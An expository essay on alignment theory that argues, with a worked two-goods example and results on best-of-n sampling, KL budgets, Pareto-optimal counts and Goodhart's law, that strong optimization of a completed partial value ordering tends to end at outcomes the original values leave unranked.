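# Why strong optimization ends up at outcomes that a partial value ordering does not rank

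## Partial value orderings and how an optimizer fills their gaps

A partial value ordering is a ranking of outcomes with gaps. It ranks one outcome as at least as good as the other in some pairs, and leaves other pairs unranked. Ordinary human values seem to be partial in this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a materially secure country without political freedoms. This person would presumably rank a free and secure country above both. But there may be no answer to which of the two available options is better, and it may be just as wrong to call them equally good.

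Gaps like this cause little trouble until someone gives the values to an optimizer, meaning any process that searches a range of options for the one with the highest score. Any two numerical scores can be compared, so whoever builds the optimizer usually replaces the partial ordering with a complete ranking, which requires filling every gap. In everyday cases, different ways of filling the gaps may lead to much the same choices. But according to one argument in AI alignment theory, hard optimization tends to select extreme outcomes, which the original values do not rank and on which the possible fillings disagree most. An arbitrary choice, perhaps one that nobody noticed making, would then have the most influence in the cases with the highest stakes.

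### Rankings built from several utility functions

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". A partial ordering requires only that every outcome is at least as good as itself and that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Standard utility theory also assumes completeness, which means that for any two outcomes A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of the theory without this assumption. A is better than B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and the two tie if both hold. If neither holds, which is possible only without completeness, the ordering does not rank the pair.

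Aumann represented such an ordering by a single utility function u, which gives A a higher value than B whenever A is better, and the same value whenever they tie. As Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out, a function like this extends the ordering without characterizing it. It ranks every pair, and nothing in u marks which of its verdicts came from the original values and which merely fill a gap. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok dealt with this in 2004 by using a whole set U of functions. In Evren's statement of their result, leaving out the expected values that it needs for outcomes that depend on chance:

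A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

U is the set of admissible utility functions. The ordering ranks one outcome at least as high as another when every function in U does, and leaves the two unranked when the functions conflict. If each function represents a different member of a group, the result is the Pareto ordering, which *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) gives as the most prominent case of incomplete preferences in a group. The functions can also represent one person who considers several ways of weighing two goods reasonable.

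Here is an example small enough to check by hand. An outcome consists of an amount x of one good and an amount y of another, neither of them negative. The admissible functions are

u_w(x, y) = wx + (1 − w)y, for every weight w from 0.4 to 0.6.

These are the values of someone who is sure that the two goods matter about equally but has no view on the exact weight. The optimizer has a budget R and can bring about any outcome in the feasible set x + y ≤ R. Since u_w is linear in w, two outcomes ranked the same way at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 are ranked that way at every weight in between.

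With R = 10, (6, 3) is worth 4.2 at w = 0.4 and 4.8 at w = 0.6, while (3, 4) is worth 3.6 and 3.4. Every admissible function ranks (6, 3) higher, even though it contains less of the second good. But (7, 3) is worth 4.6 at w = 0.4 and 5.4 at w = 0.6, while (3, 7) is worth 5.4 and 4.6, so the ordering does not rank this pair. In general, giving up one unit of y for k units of x is an improvement if k is at least 1.5 and makes things worse if k is at most 2/3. Between those rates, the ordering does not rank the outcomes before and after the trade.

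(The example is also mathematically safe. Aumann (1964) published a correction to the earlier paper, one of whose theorems was false as it stood, but holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ordering. Here the functions at the two end weights do.)

### Silence and ties

An unranked pair of outcomes is not the same as a tie. The standard test is to improve one outcome slightly and check whether it becomes better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's case of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so the careers were not equal to begin with.

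The same thing happens in the example. Adding half a unit of each good to (7, 3) gives (7.5, 3.5), which may or may not be within the budget. At w = 0.4 the improved outcome is worth 5.1, less than the 5.4 of (3, 7), so the ordering still does not rank the two. The addition has to exceed 0.8 units of each good before every admissible function assigns the improved outcome a higher value than (3, 7). If the two original outcomes were tied, any addition would have been enough. No two different outcomes in this example tie, because only outcomes with identical amounts of each good have equal value at both end weights.

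Philosophers disagree about why some pairs of outcomes seem to be unranked. Some think that the outcomes are comparable but we don't know how they compare. John Broome and others attribute the apparent gap to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par", and Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity as a case where it is permissible to prefer either outcome. A set of admissible functions can model all of these views. If we are ignorant, its members are candidates for the one true ranking. If "better" is vague, they are ways of making it precise, and on Rabinowicz's analysis they are permissible preferences. The formal definition therefore doesn't settle which view is right, though the answer affects how much one loses by choosing wrongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen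 and Rigotti (2023) as empirical evidence that real people have such gaps.

### Completions and tie-breaks

A completion of a partial ordering ranks all outcomes, filling every gap while preserving the original rankings. Nishimura and Ok require that if A ≽ B in the original, A is at least as good as B in the completion, and that if A is strictly better than B in the original, it is also strictly better in the completion.

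Without the demand about strict verdicts, a ranking that makes all outcomes equal would count as a completion of every ordering, since it never contradicts an "at least as good as". The demand also guarantees that an optimizer returns an undominated option, meaning a feasible option such that no other feasible option is better according to the partial ordering. Suppose an optimizer maximizes a function that keeps every strict verdict, and returns A. If some feasible B were better than A, the function would have given B a higher value, and A would not have been the maximum. Evren, following Aumann, sees this guarantee as the main merit of such functions. Without the demand, the optimizer could return a dominated option.

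Even an admissible function can give equal value to two outcomes that the ordering ranks strictly. Evren warns that a set of the kind Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok use will typically contain such a function. In the two-goods example, the end weights do this. At w = 0.4, the outcomes (5, 3) and (2, 5) are both worth 3.8, while every other admissible weight gives (5, 3) the higher value. An optimizer using w = 0.4 to choose between just these two might return the worse one. Any weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 avoids the problem and yields a completion.

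A tie-break is whatever selects one completion over another, such as the choice of 0.45 over 0.55 in the example. The name is customary, although the outcomes it decides between are unranked rather than tied. Five outcomes with no ranking among them have 541 completions, counting those that rank some of the outcomes as equal. Some completions cannot be produced by any single weight. In the example, multiplying the value at w = 0.4 by the value at w = 0.6 gives such a completion, because it puts (5, 5) above both (7, 3) and (3, 7) and ties those two.

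Nishimura and Ok propose a principled way to complete a partial ordering, which is to pick the complete ranking whose choices differ least from those of the partial ordering, with the differences summed over all possible menus. For a finite grid of two goods, where the partial ordering ranks one outcome above another only if it has at least as much of both and more of one, their method amounts to adding up the two coordinates. But it counts steps on the grid, so measuring one good in finer steps would give it a greater weight, even though the goods themselves had not changed. *The Specification Trap* (2025), drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, makes the more radical claim that values such as liberty and equality have no correct weights, because no common measure for them exists. If so, any single scale that covers them has to weight them arbitrarily.

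In machine learning the tie-break often happens without anybody choosing it. Developers of language models collect comparisons in which annotators pick the better of two responses, and then fit a reward model, which gives every response a single number. When the annotators disagree, fitting the model is an act of aggregation, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) puts it, and the final ranking should at least agree with their unanimous preferences. That is close to requiring a completion of the Pareto ordering. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that annotators pick response i over response j with probability

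1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)/β)),

where r_i and r_j are the rewards and β is the amount of noise in the judgments. Suppose the annotators' values are silent on the pair, and 60 percent of them pick i because they have to pick something. On its own, that pair would yield a reward difference of β × log 1.5, or about 0.4β, and i now ranks above j. An even split would have produced equal rewards, which is a tie and so again a verdict that the annotators' values do not contain.

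Current alignment methods generally force a choice between options and do not allow "incomparable" as an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as a flaw present from the start. A method could instead keep the whole set of undominated options rather than a single ranking, although some decision theorists argue that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

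### Optimization pressure

The argument is about strong optimization, so it needs a measure of optimization strength. The simplest comes from best-of-n sampling, which draws n options at random from some source, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 there is no optimization, and the strength increases with n.

The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a starting policy. A policy here is a probability distribution over options; for a language model, it is a distribution over possible responses to a prompt. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the optimized one, then

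KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(z) log [π(z) / π₀(z)],

where the sum runs over all options z. In words: draw an option from the optimized policy, work out how many times likelier it has become, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that has not changed at all has a divergence of zero. One that draws only from what used to be the top 1 percent of options, in their old proportions, has made each of them a hundred times likelier, which comes to log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

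*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies an optimizer that maximizes the expected score while keeping the divergence within a budget of K nats, which limits the optimization pressure. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each option z by exp(r(z)/λ), where r(z) is its score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger budget means a smaller λ and a steeper tilt towards high scores. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n sampling comes close to this solution for large n, provided that the scores are bounded and some regularity conditions hold.

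Researchers long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to convert n into nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If the source is a fair coin and heads scores higher, no number of tosses can make heads more than twice as likely, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each option is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice. In that case, n = 1,000 corresponds to about 6 nats and n = 60,000 to about 10. The best-of-n experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to n = 60,000.

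If the values of options follow a normal distribution under the starting policy, a bound that Aouad and colleagues prove limits the average gain from K nats of KL divergence to √(2K) standard deviations, or about three and a half for 6 nats. Figures like these call for caution because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy step by step, uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. They advise against using KL to compare different methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the score.

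Both measures take the range of options as given. In the two-goods example, optimization pressure can also rise through a larger R, which makes more outcomes feasible. If an optimizer draws n random points from the feasible outcomes and keeps the one with the highest u_w, then n measures how thoroughly it searches and R measures how wide a range of outcomes it can reach.

Suppose one such optimizer has the weight 0.45 and another has 0.55. Both weights are completions of the same values, which favour neither. As n and R grow, will the two optimizers end up at outcomes that the original ordering does not rank? If so, does the choice between 0.45 and 0.55 matter more there than among the modest outcomes they would have found with less search and a smaller budget?

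## The case that hard optimization ends where values are silent

In the two-goods example, the answer to both questions is yes. If the search covers every feasible outcome, the optimizer with weight 0.55 ends at (R, 0), which contains only the first good, and the optimizer with weight 0.45 ends at (0, R), which contains only the second. The ordering does not rank this pair, and the difference in value between the two grows with R. According to the general argument, something like this tends to happen whenever strong optimization meets partial values. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

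1. People's values are partial. A set of admissible utility functions represents them, and no function in the set has a better claim than the others to be the right one.
2. An optimizer maximizes a single completion. Some tie-break selected that completion, and nothing in the values favoured it over the alternatives.
3. A thorough search returns an undominated option, and the partial ordering never ranks one undominated option above another.
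4. So if there are several undominated options, the tie-break decides which of them comes about.
5. The wider the search, the further apart the undominated options lie, and the more the admissible functions disagree about them.
6. So the cost of a given tie-break, measured by some other admissible function, grows with optimization pressure.

Steps 3 and 4 are about what decides the outcome, while steps 5 and 6 are about how much that decision matters. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. If every admissible function gave all the undominated options roughly the same value, the tie-break would still decide between them, but the choice would hardly matter.

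Premise 2 can hold even though developers rarely pick weights arbitrarily, because they often learn the weights from choices that people had to make between unranked options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person in this position will look irrational to the system that learns from her. She may choose at random, and so reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again. Two rounds of data collection from her could then yield weights of 0.49 and 0.51.

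### What is left once dominated options are gone

The first claim follows almost directly from the definitions. Maximizing a completion over the whole feasible set always yields an undominated option. Neither of two undominated options can be better than the other, because the worse one would then be dominated. So the ordering either leaves them unranked or ranks them as equal, and in both cases it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

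Strong optimization avoids ending among unranked options only if one option is better than all the others. Suppose that each of n options receives a random score on each of two values, that all the scores are independent, and that one option is better than another if it scores higher on both. The option with the highest score on the first value is equally likely to hold any rank on the second, so the chance that it comes first on both is 1/n, which is 1/2 for two options and 1/1000 for a thousand. With three values and a thousand options, the chance that one option is best on all three is one in a million.

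It is also easy to work out how many options survive. Line them up by their score on the first value, highest first. The k-th option in the line is undominated exactly when its score on the second value beats those of the k − 1 options ahead of it, which has a probability of 1/k. Adding these up gives the expected number of undominated options:

H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For a thousand options, the expected number of maximal points is about 7.5. Díaz and Golin (2018) point out in *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* that the scores on the two values can follow any two distributions, as long as the scores are independent.

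The partial ordering eliminates more than 99 percent of the options without a tie-break. It ranks two random options about half the time, but it ranks none of the pairs among the seven or eight options that remain, so it cannot select one of them.

Adding more values leaves more options undominated. A recurrence in Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, gives about 29 undominated options out of a thousand for three values, and about 157 for five. They also prove that as the number of options n increases, the chance that any particular option is undominated tends to 1 if the number of values stays above log n by some fixed factor, and to 0 if it stays below by some fixed factor. For a thousand options, log n is about 7. Ilienko and Jin (2026) show in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that dominated options disappear altogether at about 2.9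 log n values, or 20 for a thousand options. With 20 values, an option beats a given rival on all of them with probability 1/2²⁰, so we expect about one case of dominance among the half a million pairs, and a tie-break would have to choose from almost the whole list.

Twenty independent values is an extreme assumption, and values that correlate across options would leave fewer options undominated. The two-goods example is less extreme, because its admissible weights differ so little. The ordering ranks two outcomes drawn at random from the feasible set x + y ≤ R in seven cases out of nine, but it ranks fewer pairs near the edge of the set and none on the budget line x + y = R. Moving along that line trades one good for the other at a rate of one for one, and the ordering does not rank outcomes that differ by a trade at any rate between 2/3 and 1.5. With a thousand random draws from the feasible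 set, about 25 options are undominated, and this number grows with the square root of the number of draws rather than its logarithm. Díaz and Golin report the same square-root growth for options spread evenly over a disc or a diamond, when dominance means scoring at least as high on both axes.

### How the disagreement grows

Every point on the budget line has the form (a, R − a), and its value is

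u_w(a, R − a) = (1 − w)R + (2w − 1)a.

This increases with a if w is above 0.5 and decreases if w is below 0.5. An optimizer with w = 0.51 therefore picks (R, 0), and one with w = 0.49 picks (0, R). At exactly 0.5, all points on the line tie. The admissible weights cover a range of 0.2, so a shift of a tenth of that range can switch the optimizer's choice from one end of the line to the other.

If the other optimizer brings about (R, 0), the loss is small as measured by the function with w = 0.49, which assigns 0.49R to that outcome and 0.51R to (0, R). The function with w = 0.4 is just as admissible, and it assigns them 0.4R and 0.6R, so by that measure one third of the available value is lost. This loss is 2 units of value when R = 10 and 200 when R = 1,000. The compensation needed also grows in proportion to R, since every admissible function ranks (R, 0) above (0, R) only if more than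 0.2R units of each good are added to (R, 0).

The loss stays at one third of the available value however large the budget gets. That share depends on the range of admissible weights. If they ran from 0.3 to 0.7, the loss would be 57 percent, and if they ran from 0 to 1, it would be 100 percent. The loss also depends on the form of the completion. The product of the values at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 would be maximized at (R/2, R/2), which every admissible function values at R/2. Weighted sums are maximized at the ends of the budget line because the line is straight. If the budget had a curved edge, their maxima might fall short of the ends.

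So far the search has been exhaustive. To see the effect of optimization pressure, suppose instead that the optimizers see the same n random points from the feasible set, and that each keeps the point it scores highest. The optimizers with weights 0.45 and 0.55 then choose the same point with probability

∫₀¹ ((10 − v²)/11)^(n−1) dv,

which is 1 for n = 1 and falls towards zero as n grows. The table gives this probability for several values of n, together with two average values according to the admissible function with w = 0.4.

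| Options drawn (n) | Chance that weights 0.45 and 0.55 choose the same option | Value at w = 0.4 of the best option for w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.4 of the option chosen with w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.33R | 0.33R |
| 2 | 88% | 0.40R | 0.39R |
| 10 | 32% | 0.51R | 0.44R |
| 100 | 0.002% | 0.57R | 0.41R |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.59R | 0.40R |
| All feasible outcomes | zero | 0.60R | 0.40R |

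With two draws, the choice of weight rarely matters, and when it does, the stakes are low. By a hundred draws, it nearly always matters. The gap between the last two columns grows from 0.01R to 0.2R, which supports the second claim, at least in this example.

The last column rises until about eight draws and then falls, a pattern the premises did not require. Up to the peak, searching harder for outcomes that are good at w = 0.55 also finds outcomes that are better at w = 0.4, because most of the improvement comes from getting closer to the budget line, where there is more to divide. Once that gain is used up, the search can raise the score only by moving along the line towards (R, 0), and each step in that direction makes the outcome worse at w = 0.4.

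A random feasible outcome is worth R/3 on average at every weight. Measured at w = 0.4, an exhaustive search could have raised this to 0.6R, but a search that uses w = 0.55 achieves a quarter of that improvement.

### Why the tails come apart

The idea that similar rankings diverge at the extremes is older than its application to partial orderings. Later writers build on the explanation in Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015), first posted in 2014 on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus. Even when two measures correlate strongly, the best on one are seldom the best on the other. For example, the players with the fastest serves are good at tennis, but they are not the very best players. Lewis thinks this pattern is too common to be explained by too much of a good thing doing harm.

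In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. In a population with ten people four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there will be around 500 at three standard deviations. The ten are likely to be unremarkable in conscientiousness. Among the 500, somebody will probably be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and that person will be richer than any of the ten. On a scatter plot, the points form an ellipse, which has no sharp corner, so the point furthest to the right is not also the highest.

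The gap depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on one measure should be about two above average on the other. (Lewis calls the 0.5 an R-squared, but his arithmetic requires the correlation itself.) The gap grows in proportion to how extreme the first measure is.

This argument supports only a mild version of step 5 when applied to admissible functions. If the amounts of the two goods varied independently and normally, with equal spread and no budget, the values at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 would have a correlation of 0.92. An outcome four standard deviations above average on one function would be about 3.7 above average on the other. The two functions disagree more as outcomes get more extreme, but both keep rising, so searching harder for high values of one still tends to raise the other. Lewis concludes that the top-scoring charity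 or career, though unlikely to be the best, is still the best bet. An argument that the extremes are dangerous must show that the functions diverge more sharply than they do in an elliptical distribution.

### Moral views and the fragility of value

The essayist Scott Alexander suggested in 2018 that moral views diverge more sharply in extreme cases than in familiar ones. Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes the central passage. Alexander argues that people formed their moral systems to fit the same familiar cases, so these systems mostly agree on those cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all hold that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Followed to the extreme, he says, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality would have everybody singing songs of praise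 in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and rule-based morality would make us all libertarians.

Alexander compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all follow the same route. Past West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

Partial orderings describe Alexander's lines well. A person might find all three moral systems partly convincing and have no view on how to weigh them. If we treat each system as an admissible function, the person's values rank the familiar cases, where the systems agree, but not the terminal stations. Strongly optimizing any one system leads to that system's terminal station. A universe of drugged rats may have no religious value at all, whereas in Lewis's ellipse the best outcome on one measure is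 still good on the other. The comparison's weakness is that it rests on invented extremes. Nobody knows what a careful utilitarian or believer would do with very large resources, and the satirical outcomes may partly reflect Alexander's choice of examples.

Stuart Armstrong describes a second way that values can fail to rank outcomes in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. In situations morally far from our own, terms that usually apply together may no longer do so, and some of our preferences can stop making sense. Armstrong opens with the Ood, a species from the television series *Doctor Who* that a character calls born to slavery. Our concept of slavery combines coercion, suffering and the frustration of the slave's own wishes. If a being were made to want to serve, some of these would apply and others would not, and it seems unclear how much of our objection should carry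 over. The gap arises because the concept fits ordinary cases but has no settled meaning outside them. One could represent this gap with admissible functions that extend the concept in different ways, but nobody would have noticed that these functions disagree before the strange case arose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long defended the more drastic claim that human value is fragile. As Carlsmith reports it, Yudkowsky holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. Leaving out a single element can be enough to cause this loss. An optimizer that lacked boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. One that didn't value contact with reality might put everyone into experience machines, and one that didn't value consciousness might build a flourishing civilization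 that nobody experiences. Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's reply that these are all rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. They remove a whole component rather than shifting its weight from 0.49 to 0.51.

According to Carlsmith, readers tend to conclude that optimizing a slightly wrong utility function very hard will probably produce a worthless or terrible future. The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is that two utility functions may be similar enough to correlate within a limited range of options, but not across the much larger range that extreme optimization searches. Finding the maximum of one function then gives you no information about the other, so the expected result is about as good, by the second function, as a random point in the larger range. If random arrangements of matter are worthless, so is the optimum. Carlsmith adds that much more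 needs to be said about when and why the correlation would break down.

The two-goods example shows how much of this still holds when both functions are admissible and the optimizer's choice is undominated. A random outcome is worth R/3, and the wrong optimum is worth only slightly more, 0.4R at w = 0.4. If the admissible weights ran from 0 to 1, the wrong optimum could be worth nothing, which is worse than random. But with weights between 0.45 and 0.55, the worst case would be 0.45R out of a possible 0.55R, so most of the value would remain. Fragility in Yudkowsky's sense therefore requires admissible functions that value extreme outcomes very differently, even if they value other outcomes similarly.

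Carlsmith points out that the argument for fragile value, usually made about humans and an AI, can also apply between humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless repetition of the best experience. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, have similar brains and styles of thought and even read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss everywhere and negative utilitarians for nothingness. Even classical utilitarians might split over slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure. Carlsmith allows that humans might converge if they reflected for long enough, though this is an empirical hypothesis that still needs a defence. Carlsmith also questions whether the future will see such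 intense optimization at all.

For partial orderings, divergence among human values matters more than divergence between humans and an alien AI, because the group whose unanimous preferences define the Pareto ordering is human. If its members' values diverge under strong optimization, an AI that perfectly served one of them, or a weighted average of them, would still be choosing between outcomes that the ordering does not rank.

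### Extremal Goodhart

The technical literature discusses the same divergence under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) considers someone who wants to achieve a goal G but can act only on a proxy M, and so selects states where M is high. It distinguishes four ways this can fail, two of which matter here.

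In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Selecting for a high M selects partly for noise, so G tends to be lower than M would indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant identify this with Lewis's "tails coming apart". In extremal Goodhart, states with an extreme M differ in kind from the ordinary states in which M tracked G, and the relationship no longer holds. This can happen because a model fitted to ordinary cases left out terms that are small there and large elsewhere, or because the relationship itself changes past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

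When this is applied to partial values, the completion is the proxy and any other admissible function is the goal. The two-goods example is then a case of extremal Goodhart in which the relationship between proxy and goal changes. The values at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 have a correlation of 0.79 over the whole feasible set, but −1 on the budget line, where a thorough search ends. The peak at eight draws also fits, since Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, take Goodhart's law to predict that optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point worsens performance on the true objective. Lewis's best-bet advice implies that regressional Goodhart alone would not cause this decline in the normal case.

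Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) isolates the mechanism in an example. The goal and proxy are correlated and normally distributed, but points outside a large ball around the origin are impossible. We draw some points and keep the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points improves both proxy and goal. With enough draws, though, the selected point approaches the point on the ball's edge where the proxy is highest, and there the goal is zero, its average. The boundary of what is possible then determines the result, and the correlation no longer matters. The budget line in the two-goods example has the same role as the ball's edge.

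The transition is hard to detect in advance. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Garrabrant compare the two kinds of failure to interpolation and extrapolation, and warn that a proxy's breakdown may not show at all under weak optimization. Weak optimization can also hide the differences between completions. The usual way to check whether a choice of weights matters is to try several and compare the results. With two draws, weights of 0.45 and 0.55 lead to the same choice 88 percent of the time, so a developer who tested them at that level of search would probably conclude that either would do.

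The disagreement never exceeds a third of the available value in the two-goods example, but it has no general limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a theorem about a measure that equals the goal plus some discrepancy. At every level of the goal, the discrepancy averages zero, and its variance can be as small as one likes compared with that of the goal. Even so, there are cases in which selecting for ever higher values of the measure drives the expected goal to minus infinity. In these cases, large discrepancies are rare everywhere but less rare for terrible outcomes than for good ones, so the very highest measurements come mostly from terrible outcomes. Two admissible functions related in this way would agree about almost all ordinary pairs, but the optimum for one would be a catastrophe for the other. The theorem establishes that such pairs of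 functions exist, but its special construction gives no reason to expect the plausible completions of anyone's actual values to be related in this way.

Goodhart's law fits this case imperfectly in one respect, because Manheim and Garrabrant assume a true goal of which the proxy is a flawed copy. None of the admissible functions is the original, and each is equally a proxy for the others. Charlie Steiner describes a similar picture, called "Relative Goodhart", in *Goodhart: Endgame*. On this view there are no True Values for a proxy to miss, and we can only compare values inferred in different ways. Steiner proposes rereading arguments that proxies diverge from true values as arguments that inferred values diverge from each other.

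The discussion of Armstrong's *very different, very adequate outcomes* treats human preferences as underdefined, so that no specific weight q between two candidate utility functions is the "true" one. It also observes that maximizing one preference tends to push the others to extreme values. The first point is close to premise 1, and the second is close to step 5. But none of Armstrong, Steiner, Lewis, Alexander, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith puts the matter in terms of incomplete orderings. The six-step argument combines ideas from all of them with the mathematics of undominated options, which mathematicians developed for other purposes.

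## The case that it depends on the shape of the options and the values

In the two-goods example, harder search made the admissible functions disagree more. But that example has a straight budget line, goods with equal prices and values that add up, and changing any of these can shrink or remove the disagreement. If so, optimization pressure alone is not enough to produce it. Steps 1 to 4 of the argument still stand, but whether steps 5 and 6 hold depends on the particular options and values.

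Most of the relevant results come from research on Goodhart's law, so they concern one true goal and one proxy. As before, the completion is the proxy and any other admissible function is the goal.

### Curved budgets and diminishing returns

If the budget is x² + y² ≤ R² instead of x + y ≤ R, the edge of the feasible set is a quarter circle. Near either end of this edge, gaining a little more of one good means giving up a lot of the other, so the optimizers stop short of the ends. With w = 0.6 the optimum is about (0.83R, 0.55R), and with w = 0.4 it is about (0.55R, 0.83R). The ordering does not rank these two outcomes, so a tie-break still decides between them. But the function with w = 0.4 assigns 0.67R to the first and 0.72R to the second. By that measure, choosing the first loses 7.7 percent of the available value, compared with a third when the edge is a straight line.

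Small shifts in the weight also matter much less. Going from w = 0.49 to w = 0.51 now moves the optimum only a short way along the edge, and the loss measured at w = 0.4 rises from 1.6 to 2.4 percent instead of jumping from zero to about 33 percent.

The size of the loss depends on how the edge of the feasible set curves. If the exponent in the budget is 1.5 instead of 2, the loss between w = 0.6 and w = 0.4 is 14 percent, and if it is 4, the loss is 2.7 percent. As the exponent grows, the feasible set approaches a square, whose corner (R, R) is best by every admissible function. If the edge bends inwards instead, as with √x + √y ≤ √R, the optima return to the ends and the loss returns to a third. No compromise helps in that case, because (R/4, R/4) is worth R/4 by every function, less than the 0.4R at the wrong end.

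Diminishing returns have the same effect as a curved budget. If the budget line stays straight but the value of an outcome is w√x + (1 − w)√y, we can write a for √x and b for √y. The value is then linear in a and b, and the budget becomes a² + b² ≤ R. This is the same quarter circle as before, so the loss is again 7.7 percent.

These percentages measure value from the empty outcome (0, 0), and they don't show how the loss grows. On the quarter circle with linear values, the loss is 0.055R, so step 6 still holds, though the loss is only a little over a quarter of that on the straight line. With square roots, a budget a hundred times as large makes the loss only ten times as large. With logarithms, the loss doesn't grow at all. An optimizer that maximizes w log x + (1 − w) log y spends a share w of its budget on the first good and the rest on the second. Choosing wrongly between w = 0.4 and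 w = 0.6 then loses 0.2 × log 1.5, or about 0.08, whatever R is. Cutting the budget by 8 percent would lose the same amount. So step 6 is false for logarithmic values if we measure the loss in value, although 8 percent of a larger budget is still more goods.

Prices also matter. Suppose each unit of the second good uses p units of the budget, so the limit is x + py ≤ R. If p is just above 2/3, the optimizer with w = 0.6 still ends at (R, 0). The function with w = 0.4 assigns 0.4R to this outcome and almost 0.9R to the other end of the line, (0, R/p), so the loss is 56 percent. No feasible set can produce a larger loss between these two functions, because neither ever assigns an outcome more than 1.5 times the value that the other does. If p is just below 2/3, every admissible weight leads to (0, R/p), which is then the only undominated option.

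So the one-third loss is specific to a straight edge whose slope falls within the range of trades that the values do not rank. It is hard to say how often real choices look like this. Diminishing returns are plausible for one person's consumption, but less plausible for someone who adds up happiness across all beings, since a second planet of happy people would presumably count for as much as the first. The moral views that Alexander and Carlsmith use to illustrate divergence are mostly additive in this way, which may be one reason those views diverge so sharply.

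### Correlated values and their extremes

When an optimizer picks from a list of options, there may be no budget line. The result then depends on how the values that two admissible functions assign vary together across the list. Suppose both sets of values are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. The option that one function ranks highest out of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean by that function and 2.92 by the other, a gap of 0.32. Out of a million options, the figures are 4.86 and 4.38, a gap of 0.49. A gap of one standard deviation would require about 10²³ options.

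These figures quantify the ellipse that Lewis describes. The gap grows without limit, as step 5 requires, but so slowly that it hardly matters. The chosen option always scores nine tenths of the maximum on the function that did not guide the choice.

Correlation measures agreement between the two functions across the whole list, but a strong optimizer picks only from the top. Statisticians measure agreement at the top with the coefficient of upper tail dependence. They calculate what share of the options in the top 1 percent by one function are also in the top 1 percent by the other, then repeat this for the top 0.1 percent, the top 0.01 percent and so on. The coefficient is the limit of this share. If it is positive, the chance that one option is best by both functions does not approach zero as the list grows.

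For a pair of normal distributions, the coefficient is zero at any correlation below 1, so different options eventually score highest on the two functions. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that a zero coefficient does not make the two independent in the tail. The second function can therefore keep rising even when a different option scores highest on it.

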